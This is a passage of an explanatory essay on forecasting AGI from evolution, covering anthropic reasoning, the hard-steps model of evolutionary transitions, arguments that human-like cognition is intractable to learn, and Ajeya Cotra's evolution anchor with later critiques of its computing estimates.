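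The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, which originally ran to about 17 million lines. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. He also lists an Anthropic proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, but gives no independent check of it.

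Claude did not work alone, since Alpöge chose the approach, but Alpöge says some of Claude's mathematics went beyond his own command of the subject. Claude, which has no body, reasoned at a level far beyond what Moravec expected of robots in the 2050s.

Robots have done much less well at household work. One of Moravec's later schedules, *Robots*, forecast that in 2010 a vacuum cleaner would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dustbag. Such machines are now common, but that took several years longer than he forecast. He expected the next step, a human-sized robot able to do most simple chores, by 2010 in some versions of the schedule and by 2020 in others. One measure of progress by the end of 2025 is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which entrants had to complete 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.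 Real homes are harder for robots than simulations, though robotics may well have improved since then.

Reliability is another obstacle. Moravec found that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A household robot that drops one plate in a thousand would soon annoy its owner, whereas a mathematician can throw away a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that the proof checker Lean accepts.

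Differences in available data and feedback may explain the order in which machines gained these skills better than evolution does. Mathematicians have written down a great deal of their work, and a computer can check an attempted proof quickly and exactly. There is no comparable record of what people's hands feel when they fold a shirt, and a robot has to practise in real time or in an imperfect simulation. Computer vision also counts against a simple evolutionary rule, because machines matched people at picking out objects in photographs years before they could do research mathematics, even though sight is far older than mathematics.

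In 2008, Moravec proposed a test of his assumptions. If computing power was not enough, he wrote, people would eventually find skills that robots still lacked even when their computers could match the whole brain. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, computers have now reached that level, and housework looks like such a skill. He could reply that his estimate was too low, or that developers haven't gathered enough training data.

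### What the order means for definitions of AGI

AI reasoning has advanced far ahead of robots' ability to do housework, so the date of AGI could depend on whether its definition includes physical work. On Moravec's schedule, that choice would have mattered less, because a robot that could reason like a human would already have had the physical skills of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey. As things stand, a system could count as LEAP's AGI or as TED-AI while robots still struggled to clear a table, and Metaculus' harder question, which includes a robotics test, could stay open for longer.

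Turing took the narrower view in 1950, hoping that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He said there was no need to be too concerned about whether the child machine had legs or eyes. A forecaster who adopts Turing's target cannot count all the time since the first nervous systems as time spent evolving intellectual abilities, because for most of that time animals could see, move and find food but could not do any mathematics.

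## Shulman and Bostrom on whether evolution's success shows that AGI is within reach

Moravec's forecasts took it for granted that engineers can build what evolution has built. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this assumption out as an argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
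2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries, so the argument could succeed even if AGI is not imminent. A disaster, a ban or a lack of interest might prevent AGI from being built. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040.

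The argument for premise 2, much like Turing's, is that people, unlike evolution, can think ahead and so should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers saw that a critic could attribute evolution's success to enormous luck. He suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in such luck has to reject premise 1. He still found premise 1 plausible, but the new wording provides no evidence about how lucky evolution was.

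Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for that evidence. They divided premise 2 into three claims:

- Evolution's success shows that intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve.
- What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- Engineers will probably do before long whatever is not extremely difficult for them.

Shulman and Bostrom granted the claim that engineers will match evolution before long. That claim needs some optimism about human ingenuity, which has to be supported from outside biology. The mathematical proofs of 2026 provide some support. But someone with enough of this optimism would not need the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution on computers, but doubted that there would be enough computing power. Most of their paper is about whether intelligence is hard to evolve.

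### What observers can learn from their own existence

Shulman and Bostrom point out that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, even if workable designs for intelligence are so rare that this happens on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The other planets have nobody to notice that evolution failed. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers can be observed from within.

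The planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence matter to engineers because they are part of the search. If evolution needs a trillion planets to produce intelligence once, its work on Earth is only a trillionth of the total, and anyone who judges the difficulty from Earth's history alone will badly underestimate it.

To see how much a person can learn from their own existence, suppose that the universe has $10^{15}$ planets with life (an illustrative number) and that someone initially considers the two hypotheses in the table equally likely.

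| | Easy hypothesis | Hard hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Living planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 in 10 | 1 in $10^{12}$ |
| Number of planets with intelligence | $10^{14}$ | 1,000 |
| Intelligent observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all members of intelligent species. All these observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. The observation therefore favours neither hypothesis, and each stays at 50%.

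This result holds only if enough planets have life. If only $10^9$ did, the hard hypothesis would imply a 0.1% chance that any intelligent species evolved anywhere. The existence of one would then favour the easy hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1, even under SSA.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If each intelligent species has about the same number of members, the odds shift in proportion to the number of planets with intelligence:

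$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{I exist})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{I exist})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{10^{14}}{10^{3}}=10^{11}$$

A person who began with even odds should now consider the easy hypothesis a hundred billion times as likely as the hard one.

The main complaint against SSA is that its supporters have no agreed rule for choosing the group that "of some kind" refers to. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone then learns that their room is one of the first ten. Under SSA this favours heads by 100 to 1, because everybody would have such a room after heads and only 1% would after tails. But if the group includes only people who have already learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the same information favours neither side. SIA largely avoids this problem, and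 gives even odds in the example with either group.

Critics of SIA object that it makes evidence almost irrelevant. If the hard hypothesis were that intelligence evolves on only one planet in $10^{1000}$, and biologists found evidence that made it a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars to a cent against it. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it, without any evidence from astronomy.

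Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, at first sight, SIA favours an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence evolving fairly reliably but usually taking several billion years. If intelligence instead evolved quickly on every planet, few observers would live on a planet as old as Earth, and other civilisations might have colonised Earth before humans appeared.

One can reject SSA's neutral answer without adopting SIA. In probability theory, the problem of old evidence is that a fact everyone already knows has a probability of 1, so it seems unable to support any theory, yet scientists routinely use known facts as evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes how Whitmire applies this problem to the origin of life. He argues that people should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose, not after.

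In the example, the chance that intelligence evolves on one particular planet is 1 in 10 under the easy hypothesis and 1 in $10^{12}$ under the hard one, which again favours the easy hypothesis by $10^{11}$ to 1. A defender of SSA can reply that nobody picked Earth in advance. People ask about Earth because they live there, and they could not have asked from a planet where intelligence never evolved.

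### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so Shulman and Bostrom turned to facts that observers would not automatically see. One is that humans appeared about four billion years after Earth became habitable, and roughly a billion years before the brightening sun will probably end complex life here.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why the time evolution took to produce humans should be so close to the time the sun allows, when the two seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than that, and that humans live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

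He modelled this with "hard steps". His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time $T$, and intelligence needs $n$ hard steps in a fixed order. Step $i$ has a constant low rate $\lambda_i$, so its average waiting time, $1/\lambda_i$, is much longer than $T$. The probability density for any particular set of step times is then very nearly $\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_n$, and the chance of completing all the steps in time is about $\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_n T^n/n!$. Dividing one by the other gives the density on planets that succeed:

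$$\frac{\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_n}{\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_n\,T^n/n!}=\frac{n!}{T^n}$$

The rates cancel, so the timing does not depend on how hard the steps were. On successful planets, the steps fall like $n$ points scattered at random along a line of length $T$. The average gap between steps is $T/(n+1)$, and so is the average gap after the last one. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes that actual times can differ a good deal from these averages.

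The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares this with picking locks by trial and error. Someone has an hour to open five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and outsiders hear only about successes. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks opened noticeably faster, but the other three took similar times, although the hardest takes a hundred times as long on average as the easiest of the three. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

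A billion-year gap in the fossil record could therefore come from a step that usually takes ten billion years or ten quadrillion. But timing does limit the number of hard steps, $n$. If Earth has been habitable for 4.2 billion years and has 1.0 billion left, $T$ is 5.2 billion years, and setting $5.2/(n+1)$ equal to 1.0 gives about four steps. Among successful planets, the chance of finishing at least as early as Earth did is $(4.2/5.2)^n$, which is 43% for four steps, 22% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Carter proposed only one or two steps in 1983 because he expected Earth to stay habitable for much longer.

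When the hard steps occurred matters more for AGI than how many there were. The origin of life may have been extremely unlikely, but AI developers do not have to repeat it. If there were four hard steps and the last one produced humans, the model gives a 63% chance that the other three all came before the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago. It gives less than a 0.5% chance that any of them came in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that there was probably no more than one hard step after the split. But a single step could still be a serious obstacle for engineers, because the model does not limit how hard it was.

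The timing of evolutionary steps can also fail to reveal some kinds of difficulty. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets but usually be of a kind that cannot develop into human-level intelligence. If the first kind to appear filled the available niches, most planets would never produce human-level intelligence. The few successful planets would have the same timing as they would without this obstacle, so their fossil records would not show that they had been lucky. Engineers could also get stuck with an unsuitable design, although they can abandon one more easily than evolution can.

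Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. Hard steps can then come in quick succession, so earlier estimates of their number may be too low. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the steps will also come closer together towards the present. More of them might therefore have come after nervous systems appeared, which makes the 63% figure less certain.

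### How rare the fossil record makes intelligence

Carter assumed the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard they were. They used up to four steps: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including all animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence.

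They had no good prior estimate of how long each step should take, so they gave every order of magnitude the same probability, from a few minutes, the time a fast bacterium needs to divide, to $10^{19}$ years. They then updated on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers can only see histories in which every step happened in time. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps but hardly any evidence against very slow ones.

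With all four steps, the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence fell from 18% to 0.03% after the update. The probability that the chance is more than one in $10^{12}$ fell from 39% to 1.4%.

These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil record fits an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of $10^{19}$ years, so the upper limit set on the average wait determines how much weight the slowest rates get. In a model with three steps, lowering that limit to 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a 10% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable. They also accept that SIA, if correct, would greatly undermine their conclusion. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) more cautiously calls humanity's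 late arrival only "weak evidence" that life rarely develops intelligence.

The figures also cover the whole sequence of steps, three of which AI developers can skip. They cannot skip human intelligence, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues connect with language. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that complex language might have needed a rare combination of gene variants that were not useful separately. If so, evolution could have needed extraordinary luck to produce it. But AI developers do not need the same luck, because they can train their systems on what people have already written.

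### The case that there were no hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason why humans came so late, which is that Earth was unsuitable for them until recently. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly, because he could think of no reason for a long delay, but slowly rising oxygen is such a reason.

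Supporters of hard steps also point out that events such as the origin of eukaryotes seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that an event can look unique without having been unlikely, because other lineages in which it happened may have died out and left no trace. For example, plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

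The first organisms to gain an ability can also prevent others from evolving it later, by taking up the resources they would need or by changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which rising oxygen delayed the later steps. It made fast steps more plausible, but still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving is below one in $10^{12}$. Because that test used the same very wide range of waiting times, it will not persuade anyone who objects to the range. Watson takes a middle position, keeping the hard steps but adding the hundreds of millions of years that the planet took to respond to them, which leaves time for only two or three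 hard steps.

Telescopes may eventually help to decide between these views. If Mills and colleagues are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects astronomers to find, at most, planets with simple life and almost no oxygen. These observations would still reveal little about the last step, from animals to human-level intelligence, which matters most for AI. But if a lack of oxygen delayed that step, the delay is no reason to think that intelligence is hard to design, because computers do not need oxygen.

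### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Repeated evolution is more direct evidence than timing. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, but a second case is not guaranteed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which human evolution did not require. Suppose echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers under one hypothesis and on all of them under another. Finding it on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1, even under SSA.

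Several animals have evolved complex behaviour separately from humans:

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crow | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, hiding food from thieves by deception |
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising itself in a mirror |

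A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The octopus is probably the most informative case, because its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. From that starting point, evolution produced learning, memory and tool use in at least two very different kinds of brain. These abilities are therefore unlikely to be extremely hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

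The evidence is weaker for anything the animals inherited from that common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, so their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. Some less visible feature of the ancestor may also have been essential. Eyes, for example, differ greatly between humans, octopuses and flies, but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Shared luck in Earth's geology or in avoiding meteor impacts matters less, because it is unlikely to correspond to a problem for AI designers.

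The animals may also have a kind of intelligence that cannot develop into general intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but small improvements cannot turn it into AGI. Octopus or crow brains might have similar limits that their behaviour does not reveal.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution does not show how hard the final stage of its evolution is. The lack of other such species is only weak evidence that this stage is hard, because the first species to develop technology may take over the niche and drive its competitors to extinction. Researchers still debate whether humans did this to the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues also question how unusual humans are, since other species also use tools, solve problems and learn socially. But a species can have each of these abilities to some degree without being able to build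 a scientific civilisation, and among living species, only humans have built one.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence is not hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. The evidence is best for the stretch from early nervous systems to animals like crows, and much weaker for the steps before and after.

### The claim that learning human-like cognition is intractable

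Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that AGI is out of reach for a reason that does not depend on biology. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle large cases. The proof is about systems that learn from data, as today's leading AI models do.

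Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains the proof and argues that it fails. The learner in the proof receives examples of situations together with what people did in them. It must then find a program, below some maximum length, that chooses a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. The proof links this task to a decision problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already consider intractable:

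1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples of inputs and outputs. They know that either a short, efficient program predicts every output, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and they have to work out which is true.
2. Suppose a fast method existed for learning human-like behaviour from examples.
3. Applying this method to the Perfect-vs-Chance examples would show which case is true, because the method would beat guessing only if a good program existed.
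4. A fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance is impossible if the problem is intractable, so the fast learning method cannot exist either.

Guerzhoy objects to step 3. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its outputs like a secret code. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, because it could still fail on scrambled data.

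He supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

This objection to the proof as it stands is convincing, but it leaves open whether someone could repair the proof, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable. One possible repair would be to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated algorithms, including ones that scramble information, but they usually need pen and paper, and the task may become much easier to learn if the data include their written working. A repaired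 proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at some tasks than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited images.

Evolution produced human cognition, but that is not a counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues' intractability theorem. The theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution had no humans to copy. It also concerns how the difficulty grows as the problem gets larger, which a single success at one size cannot contradict. Moreover, a search that nearly always fails can still succeed on one planet in a trillion, and observers would exist only on that planet. Evolution does refute the broader claim that no physical process can produce human-level cognition, but that claim is not part of the theorem.

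A human child is a closer comparison, since children learn much of their behaviour from other people. Children's success suggests that a learner with the right inductive biases can pick up human-like cognition from limited experience. However, children get many of those biases from evolution, so their success does not show how hard it would be for engineers to find equally good ones.

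## Cotra's evolution anchor and the computing needed to repeat evolution

Engineers who could not work out how to design intelligence might still repeat the process that produced it. They would simulate a population of animals on a computer, let the cleverest ones breed, and continue for as many generations as it took. Any inductive biases that children inherit from evolution would then appear in the simulation too. Whether this is feasible depends on how much computing evolution's search amounts to, and estimates run from about $10^{40}$ to $10^{60}$ FLOP. The best known is $10^{41}$ FLOP, the "evolution anchor" in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

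### An estimate from insect brains

Shulman and Bostrom had already made a rough estimate in 2012. They left out everything before the first neurons, because computers run on electricity and nobody needs to evolve the chemistry of a cell again. In a simulation, most of the computing would go on finding out how well each animal copes, which means running its brain. They therefore counted neurons:

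1. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly ($10^5$), there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Other animals might raise the total to $10^{25}$. Humans hardly affect it, because before agriculture they had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons between them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models cost up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat many neurons together might cost 1,000 times less than the simple one.
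4. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life.

Shulman and Bostrom gave the result as a speed of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small, because even the least demanding model on their list requires $10^{25}\times 1\times 10^{9}=10^{34}$ FLOP/s. With that correction, a year-long run would take about $3\times10^{41}$ to $4\times10^{51}$ FLOP in total.

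The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. After a century of growth at that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach only $10^{31}$ FLOP/s.

Engineers could search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An animal in a dangerous place may also die before its intelligence has brought a net benefit. Engineers could select directly for scores on intelligence tests and make the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such improvements would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so their estimate was too uncertain to yield a date.

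### Cotra's estimate from worms

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned readers that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked them not to spread the main graphs widely. Her report asks how much computing it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train transformative AI, whose impact would at least match the Industrial Revolution's. The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods are only about as efficient as natural selection. Training would then take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation, which comes down to one line:

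$$10^{16}\text{ seconds}\times10^{21}\text{ animals}\times10^{4}\text{ FLOP/s per animal}=10^{41}\text{ FLOP}$$

The time is 600 million years, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Cotra also describes it as about a billion years, but a difference of less than a factor of two doesn't matter here.

Cotra treated the average animal in evolution's search as something like a nematode, a tiny worm. There are between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ nematodes, and Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, for a total of about $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. Today's seven or eight billion humans, at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, come to nearly the same total, but there were far fewer humans for almost all of the search.

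The simple-neuron version of the 2012 estimate totals about $3\times10^{44}$ FLOP, over 3,000 times Cotra's total. It is higher partly because Shulman and Bostrom counted more neurons and partly because they allowed more FLOP for each. They assumed 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, while Cotra's figure works out to about 33, based on the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*.

Nobody has measured these rates. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that published estimates for the human brain alone range from $10^{12}$ to $7\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s. If the worm's figure is as uncertain, the evolution anchor could be wrong by several orders of magnitude even if its method is sound.

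### The other anchors

Cotra combined the evolution anchor with five others, weighting each by how likely she thought it was to be right. She did not expect training to require $10^{41}$ FLOP. The medians in the table come from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | $10^{27}$ | 5% |
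| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | About $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | Between the two | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback that can take years | About $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
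| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

She kept back the remaining 10% in case none of the anchors held.

A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP in thirty years. Cotra's lifetime anchor is a thousand times higher because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts.

For the neural network anchors, she imagined a model that uses about as much computing per second as a brain, and multiplied three quantities:

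$$\text{training FLOP}=\text{FLOP per second}\times\text{horizon in seconds}\times\text{number of examples}$$

The number of examples grows with the size of the model. The horizon is how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but a manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. If feedback takes a week instead of a second, training takes about 600,000 times as much computing.

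When Cotra's anchors are ordered from least to most computing, their cumulative weight reaches 50% within the medium-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor therefore has very little effect on her median date and mainly makes very late dates more likely.

### From FLOP to a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated when somebody would be able to pay for the training. The account in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives three trends, each with a limit:

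- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it is a millionth of its 2020 level.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years. For the evolution anchor, they can eventually reduce it by a factor of 100,000.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of American GDP.

Over thirty years, cheaper computing adds about 3.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms another 3.5 and higher spending about 6, for a total of 13. The largest runs of 2020 took around $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a developer in 2050 could do the equivalent of a run of about $10^{36}$ FLOP. That would be enough for every anchor except evolution and perhaps the long-horizon network.

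Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022). In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040.

On the evolution anchor alone, the chance reaches 50% only in about 2090 and then stays there, because the limits in Cotra's model together allow about 17 orders of magnitude of improvement on 2020 ($6+5+6$). That raises the affordable amount of computing from $10^{23}$ to about $10^{40}$ FLOP. The evolution anchor happens to lie close to this maximum, so after about 2070 only economic growth brings it any nearer.

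### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra counted only the computing done by nervous systems, but repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. Sempere compared this with training a program to play Go, which requires simulating the board as well as the player. He did not know how detailed the environment would have to be and suggested two extremes, the video game *Minecraft* and the whole Earth at the precision of a weather model.

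Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computing two simulated environments would add. A computer that can run *Minecraft* performs about $5\times10^{11}$ FLOP/s, so running it for a billion years would add about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP. The hardware for simulating the Earth's atmosphere would add about $4\times10^{29}$ FLOP. Both amounts are negligible compared with $10^{41}$ FLOP.

These comparisons may make the evolution anchor look better than it is, because a computer running *Minecraft* simulates a world for one player, not for $10^{21}$ worms. If the simulated world were given as much computing as the brains, $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, the total would only double. That would be enough to run *Minecraft* separately on every five-by-five-metre patch of the Earth's surface. But it would be only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, which is very little for simulating a body and the soil around it. The evolution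 anchor could therefore include a fairly rich world for large animals without growing much, but not a realistic one for every worm.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes a more radical objection. Natural selection acts on DNA, and a weak heart or a drought can affect which DNA survives, as a brain can. Meandering Moose therefore counted atoms instead of only neurons. The estimate assumes $10^{28}$ atoms per person, $10^{10}$ people, a further factor of $10^6$ for everything else, and one FLOP per atom per second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution, that comes to $10^{60}$ FLOP. (The post gives $10^{70}$, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to a typo.) A real molecular simulation would need far more than one FLOP per atom per second.

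Shulman and Bostrom had already addressed this point. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that imitates nature most closely. An artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning could need much less computing and work better. This is plausible, but nobody has evolved general intelligence this way. Someone who trusts evolution only because it worked in nature cannot assume that it would also work in an artificial world that needs less computing.

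### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil tried to avoid choosing a level of detail by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, he starts with the $4\times10^{24}$ joules the Earth receives from the sun each year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, and at the temperature of outer space, the Earth's energy would allow about $10^{47}$ erasures a year. Erdil then lowers this figure because each FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, the Earth is much warmer than space, real systems use far more energy than the limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. This leaves $10^{36}$ FLOP a year, or $10^{45}$ over a billion years.

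Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit was too generous and used the efficiency of the human body instead, which lowered their upper bound to $2\times10^{40}$ FLOP. That figure is hard to reconcile with the method they describe. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs $5\times10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield $2\times10^{47}$ FLOP, and the whole body is only about five times less efficient than the brain. Removing two or three orders of magnitude for sunlight that evolution did not use brings the brain-based figure close to Erdil's $10^{45}$, so his bound seems safer.

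### Luck, architecture and waste

Evolution may have been unusually lucky on Earth. Erdil estimated that correcting for this luck would raise the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, to $10^{47}$ FLOP. He started from a model of Robin Hanson's in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in $10^{20}$. Running one search for longer is much more useful than keeping the best of many separate searches, so a single long search could replace many planets. It would need far less computation than the $10^{61}$ FLOP given by multiplying the anchor by the number of planets. Erdil thought no correction was needed if the important abilities all appeared in the last ten million years.

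Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, objected that evolution also searched through different kinds of brain. Brains have feedback loops, change their own wiring during life and follow more complicated rules than the neural networks of 2020. Engineers might not know how to describe a range of designs wide enough to include the human one. Lin did not quantify this objection. In a full rerun of evolution, $10^{41}$ FLOP would cover the search, because Cotra counts the activity of every brain that evolution tried. The objection is more serious for a developer who uses $10^{41}$ FLOP on a single design from 2020, since that design might not be capable of general intelligence at any size. Cotra assumed that, given enough computing, researchers could probably make the algorithms of 2020 work within a few years of trying.

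The wastefulness of natural selection, by contrast, is a reason to think the evolution anchor overestimates the computing needed. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the anchor deserves a weight of only about 3% because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than the methods AI developers use. Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings of 5 to 25 orders of magnitude support his argument, and even the middle value would exceed Erdil's largest correction for luck.

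### What the report got wrong about growth

Most of the error in Cotra's forecast had little to do with biology. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 review, which compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans. The comparison uses "effective computing", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

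| | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective computing | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
| Of which algorithms | About 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Of which computing | About 2.8x | 3.6x |

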